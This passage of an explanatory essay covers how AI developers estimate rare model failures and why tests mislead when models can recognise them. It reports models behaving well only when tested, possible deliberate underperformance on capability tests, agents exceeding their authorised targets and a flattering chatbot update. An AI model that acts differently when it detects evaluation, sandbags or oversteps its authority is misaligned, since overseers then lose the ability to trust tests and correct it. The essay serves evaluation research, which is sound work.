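t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone much more confident than this needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products. We have little evidence of either kind for language models. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and a new release can differ from the last in ways its developer didn't intend.

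Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in some respects. A developer can run millions of conversations at once, and many chatbot failures are minor enough that a rate of one in a million would be acceptable. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible. They add that doubts about the test equipment and about how failures are identified then matter more. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

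A developer could also add a second safeguard, such as a model that blocks harmful responses. If each safeguard fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are difficult for every version. Suppose both safeguards fail only on the hardest 1% of requests, and each independently fails on 1% of those. Each still fails once in 10,000 uses, but both fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all requests. Safeguards built on the same language model are especially likely to share weaknesses.

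### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can get more information from each request by measuring how likely it is to make the model fail. A model's responses vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

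They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then take the ten highest-scoring requests in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line gives Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* should reach:

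−log Q(n) = c / nᵏ,

where the fitted line determines *c* and *k*. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. The theory allows three general shapes for the extremes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, one request in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests would probably not include such a request, but the method forecasts that one will turn up in real use.

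To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For four Claude models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

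Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one prewritten sentence, which takes little computation to measure. But real users can get the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

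The method has not been tested at the scale of a popular chatbot. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, but forecasting a billion uses from 10,000 tests would mean covering 100,000 times as many. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

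*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two further problems. The line may not stay straight beyond the test data, and a kind of request missing from the test may be much riskier than the rest. Suppose one request in 50,000 is in a language in which the model rarely refuses anything. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast will describe only the other languages.

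### Making rare failures common

When a request rarely produces a particular behaviour, measuring how often it does so normally takes thousands of responses to that request. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 varied responses to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

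They reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became common, then sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. Each harmful answer *x* counts as

p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

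Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests, with good results. But they divided the reworded requests at random, so the test set and the "unseen" set could contain different wordings of the same question. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Forecasting under these conditions was much easier than forecasting real use.

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives an example. Suppose the original model occasionally calls a user a buffoon, while the altered model usually says "numbskull". The tester will see many numbskulls, correctly calculate that the original model hardly ever uses the word, and underestimate how often it insults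 users. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the samples to partial responses that seem to be heading towards failure.

Both of these approaches need access to the inside of the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only its responses. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces more than 5,000, and one in ten of those produces more than 20,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces more than 20,000 words. At each stage, they search for new prompts near the ones that have come closest to the rare event.

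Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long responses. A program generated the prompts from the geometry of another model's vocabulary, so the results are useful for comparing models but, as the researchers say, don't estimate rates in real use. The method also requires failures that can be measured on a scale from mild to severe. Response length can be measured this way, but a model may state a lethal drug dose without having come close to doing so in any earlier response.

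These methods work best when the tester can define both the inputs and the failures exactly. Kim and colleagues used a program that learned which numbers in a mathematics question caused mistakes and sampled those more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. On one question, the researchers could distinguish two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

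### Checking an output and checking a behaviour

Nobody needs to estimate a failure rate if a program can check every output before anyone uses it. A proof checker such as Lean rejects faulty proofs whether the model that wrote them was careless or trying to deceive, so even a model that writes 999 faulty proofs for every sound one can be useful.

A claim about a model's behaviour covers every response it might give, including those nobody has seen. Dijkstra addressed this problem for ordinary programs by proposing to prove them correct from their text instead of testing them. Such a proof requires a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. A list-sorting program's specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in the right order.

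There is no agreed specification for "honest" or "harmless". Suppose a frightened patient asks about a treatment, and a chatbot describes the benefits accurately but doesn't mention the low survival rate. Some people would call this dishonest, while others would say it's kind and the patient can ask for the figure. Before anyone can prove that a model is always honest, someone has to settle such cases in terms precise enough for a computer.

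Even if a rule were precise, it would be hard to prove that the model itself always follows it. A language model normally gives every possible sentence a probability above zero, so a proof could at best show that a forbidden sentence is extremely unlikely. The proof would have to cover every possible prompt and account for billions of parameters whose individual roles are mostly unknown.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that verification has gone much further than many people expected. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs had yet done so. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) notes that researchers have since verified complete operating system kernels, the central programs that control a computer. Language models can now write computer-checked proofs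 of major theorems, which should also make software easier to verify.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system for it. For AI, this suggests putting a small, verified program between the model and anything it could damage. For example, a bank could require every payment by an AI agent to go through a program that blocks any payment over £100 unless a person has approved it. The bank could then prove that the program enforces this rule whatever the model writes, without having to understand the model.

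But the guarantee covers only what the rule mentions. The agent could still send 50 payments of £80 to a fraudster. A daily limit would reduce the loss, but the bank can't use a limit on amounts to check whether the recipient is honest. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that a proof about any software applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Brucker also questions whether proof makes testing unnecessary.

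Formal guarantees will probably be most useful for agents whose harmful actions are easy to define, such as deleting a file or moving money. A chatbot that gives medical advice may cause harm with a sentence that is true but misleading, and its developer will still have to estimate how often that happens by having a fallible judge assess a sample of conversations.

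## What can tests show when a model can tell that it is being tested?

Estimating a failure rate from a sample of conversations makes sense only if the model behaves in them as it would in any others. Some models can tell tests from other conversations. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it and would prefer everyone to be honest about this.

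A model has test awareness if its behaviour depends on signs that someone is evaluating it. A sign could be as slight as an invented company name or an unusually tidy question. Researchers usually say "evaluation awareness", and often use the term for recognising a test, whether or not the model then behaves differently.

Running more tests of the same kind helps detect rare failures, but it doesn't help when a model behaves differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose model A always reports the errors it finds in a company's accounts, while model B conceals 1% of them. If a model reports the error in each of 300 tests, the odds that it is B rather than A fall to about 5% of what they were (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Now suppose B conceals errors only when the company seems real, and every test uses a company that B can tell is invented. Both models then pass every test, so the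 results don't change the odds, however many tests we run.

### Two models with the same results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a general theorem. An evaluation regime is a fixed testing procedure, which determines the conversations that testers can observe. A policy gives the probability of each response,

π(a | h, z),

where *a* is the response, *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is any information the model has that is related to whether it is in a test. A hypothesis about the model specifies its policy in every possible conversation, including those that nobody tests.

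Two hypotheses can give the model's responses the same probabilities in every conversation the tests can produce, for every *z* that can occur there, but different probabilities elsewhere. For a given *z*, the probability of a whole test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's responses. This product is the same under both hypotheses, because the testers also follow the same procedure under both. It remains the same when we average over the values of *z* that occur in tests. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does every score calculated from the transcripts.

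Bayes' rule shows what this does to our beliefs:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results | hypothesis 1) / P(results | hypothesis 2).

Passing the tests rules out many possible models, but the tests can't show which of the remaining models we have, because all of them would have produced the same results.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing lava. Guard rails always surround the bridge in tests, but are present only half the time elsewhere. A robust agent avoids the lava either way, while a conditional agent takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guard rails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps.

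| Runs that failed | In tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robust agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional agent | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs, so the conditional agent failed eight times in the tests and the robust agent failed nine times. With eight failures, the usual upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.014%. The conditional agent's failure rate outside the tests is more than 3,000 times higher than that.

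### What the theorem assumes

Santos-Grueiro assumes that testers see only some of the possible conversations, that models are flexible enough to respond to signs of a test, and that at least two hypotheses agree in the tests but differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption. The theorem therefore shows that a model with perfect test results could behave differently elsewhere, but not how likely this is.

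Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to behave differently when it receives a signal that it is being evaluated. This shows that such models are possible, even if training favours simple solutions and separate behaviour for tests makes a model more complicated. But it is weak evidence about how often they arise when nobody is trying to make one.

Santos-Grueiro still considers tests necessary, because they can reveal violations and filter out incompetent models, and does not treat good results as a sign of deception. But good results in one regime do not prove how the model behaves everywhere. Violations can also be hard to interpret, since a model might misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences.

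### Accident or strategy

A model can react to signs of a test without the reaction serving any goal. Santos-Grueiro's simulation includes a third agent that relies on the guard rails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A language model could be fragile in a similar way if it had learned to refuse dangerous requests in the formal wording of a safety benchmark but not in everyday slang. The conditional agent instead uses the guard rails to choose between two goals. Santos-Grueiro calls this strategic dependence and notes that it doesn't require self-awareness or human-like intention.

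The theorem covers both cases, since the two agents would look the same in the original tests. But a developer should respond to them differently. Fragility is an ordinary failure to generalise, and training on more varied requests may fix it. The same training might only teach a strategic model to rely on a different sign.

Testers can expose either problem if they guess which sign the model is using to recognise a test. If they removed the guard rails from half of their test layouts, the conditional agent would fail about half of its runs, and a few dozen runs would show it. With a language model, they could set the same task once with a real-looking company and once with an invented one. But they can only vary the signs they think of, and the model may be using another.

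### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, the researchers chose up to five questions that worked well with it, such as whether the conversation was part of a real workflow or an assessment. A transcript's score is the share of answers that call it a test.

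The measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies, the newest model did best. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.83 across OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 across Google's.

The mix of transcripts makes the task a little easier than it sounds. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with only 56% of the real ones, and the rest showed agents at work. A program that labelled every chat a test and every agent transcript real would score 0.60. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

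Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what these models notice without prompting, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. The evaluation firm Apollo Research found such mentions in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade outlet Forkast. For GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast gives 41.1%. These differences are hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though they didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

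The problem persists in the newest models. In a November 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course.

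### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test affects the result only if it changes how the model behaves. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite several of these, and in each the change shifted behaviour relevant to safety. So recognition can change behaviour, but Li and colleagues don't report how large the shifts were, which a developer would need to know to correct a test result.

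A simple model shows how much the size matters. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate *m* in the rest and in real use. The tests will then show a rate of

(1 − r) × m.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the tests will understate how often it misbehaves. If it recognises 80% of the tests and misbehaves in 1% of them overall, the real rate is 5%, because all the misbehaviour comes from the 20% it didn't recognise. If it recognises every test, the tests will show no misbehaviour, whatever the real rate.

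The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to interpret a test in which a model never misbehaves. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), disputes that this shows better alignment, partly because the model may have recognised the test.

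The recognition rate that Apollo measured couldn't explain the whole result. If GPT-6 Astra had recognised 41% of these tests and otherwise behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have gone too far about 28% of the time. Either it really had improved, or it recognised nearly all the tests and mostly didn't mention it. Apollo used different tests, so the recognition rate here could be much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

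Test awareness could also make a model look less capable than it is. Two experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at thinking up biological threats, and Mowshowitz suspects that it recognised the test and performed below its ability. This is a guess, and other outside evaluators disagreed about the model's progress in biology, so it may just be weak at that task. Still, a low score is even weaker evidence of inability than usual when the model recognises tests.

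### Tests built from real usage

Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that the less information a model has about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use, and expresses this limit in terms of mutual information.

Suppose half of a set of conversations are tests and half are real, and the model misbehaves in a share *g* of the tests and a larger share *f* of the real conversations. An observer who guesses "real" whenever the model misbehaves, and "test" otherwise, will be right with probability

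½f + ½(1 − g) = ½ + ½(f − g).

The observer's only clue is the model's behaviour, which depends only on what the model could see. So if the best possible guess from everything the model sees is right with probability *b*, the observer can't do better than *b*, and therefore

f − g ≤ 2b − 1.

If the best guess is right 55% of the time, the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If nobody could do better than a coin toss, the rates would have to be equal.

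This is a good reason to build realistic tests, but the guarantee is weak for rare behaviour. To be sure that a model with no failures in tests fails in fewer than one in 1,000 real conversations, a developer would need tests so realistic that the best guess at whether a conversation was a test was right no more than 50.05% of the time. Existing benchmarks are much less realistic than that. An AUROC of 0.89 means that the best guess would be right at least 76% of the time on an evenly split set, so the failure rates in tests and in real use could differ by more than 50 percentage points.

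The most realistic test material is what people have already asked, and OpenAI's replays of recent conversations start from these real messages. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's view that the model had improved, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall from 48% to zero on the purpose-built test. Test awareness is one possible reason for the difference, though the two exercises also looked for different behaviour.

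A conversation replayed with a new model still contains traces of the original model, even after the new model has rewritten the last few messages. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations and then judge how much the results looked like tests. The identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in those judgements. The traces didn't necessarily reveal that a conversation was a replay.

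Agents pose a further difficulty because testers can't let an untested agent send real emails or delete real files, so they have to simulate the results of its actions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a method in which a language model reads part of a transcript and estimates the probability that it comes from real use. Testers can use these estimates to choose more convincing simulations, but if the model being tested is more capable than the model making the estimates, it may notice signs that the other overlooks.

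Records of past use also contain few of the situations that worry people most, such as an agent finding a password it could misuse. Testers have to invent these situations, which may look suspicious because real opportunities for serious wrongdoing are rare. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is, so that readers know which results to trust least.

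### Watching the model after release

Real use is the only setting where a developer doesn't have to worry about realism. Observing it overcomes the theorem's main obstacle, because the developer sees some of the conversations in which the two hypotheses differ. In the accounts example, a single concealed error at a real company would rule out model A.

If a model misbehaves far more often after release than it did in tests, test awareness is one possible explanation. OpenAI's predictions from replayed conversations were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, which suggests that test awareness did not greatly distort the results for most of the behaviours it measured. These behaviours were common enough to count in a sample, so the comparison offers little reassurance about rare and serious ones.

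OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and says this takes a significant amount of computing. The monitors miss any misbehaviour they don't recognise.

The larger drawback is that someone may already have been harmed. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra among its own staff. This works for faults that appear often and early. But a model might be able to recognise a limited release, just as it can recognise a test, and behave well with a small group of AI researchers but differently with the public.

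### Reading internal activity

The theorem applies only to evidence from a model's inputs and outputs. Two models that give the same answers may still compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro points out that a tester who could observe this difference could tell the models apart, but does not claim that current tools can give firm guarantees.

Even an unreliable internal check could therefore provide evidence that more tests of the same kind can't. Suppose a check raises an alarm for 80% of models that behave differently outside tests and for 10% of those that don't. If the odds that a model behaves differently outside tests are 1 to 20 before the check, the absence of an alarm multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, lowering them to 1 to 90. But the 80% figure is hard to verify. Researchers would need a collection of models known to behave differently outside tests, and the ones they can make on purpose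 may not resemble those that arise by accident.

A common check is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to predict something about its input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes fitted to 200 prompts from real chats and 200 from tests. The probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in every model studied. The difference was visible in base models, became much clearer after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little in later training.

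A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the distinction between tests and ordinary use. Test questions differ from everyday chat in subject and style, and the probe might detect only those differences. Researchers can look for evidence that the model uses the distinction by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. If they suppress the pattern associated with recognising a test and the model starts to misbehave, that is evidence that recognition was holding the misbehaviour back. They also need to check that an unrelated pattern of the same strength doesn't have the same effect, since any large disturbance might make a model behave badly.

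Steering doesn't require a full understanding of the model. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. But outsiders usually can't use steering on leading models, because the companies don't give them access to the models' internal activity.

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, describe three general weaknesses of internal methods. These methods mostly detect concepts that researchers already know to look for, they can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the concepts they find may have little to do with how the model performs. Behavioural tests measure what the model does, which is what people care about. Reis and La Cava therefore want developers to combine internal and behavioural methods, and to check a model with different methods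 from those they used to train it. Otherwise training may remove only the problems that the check can detect.
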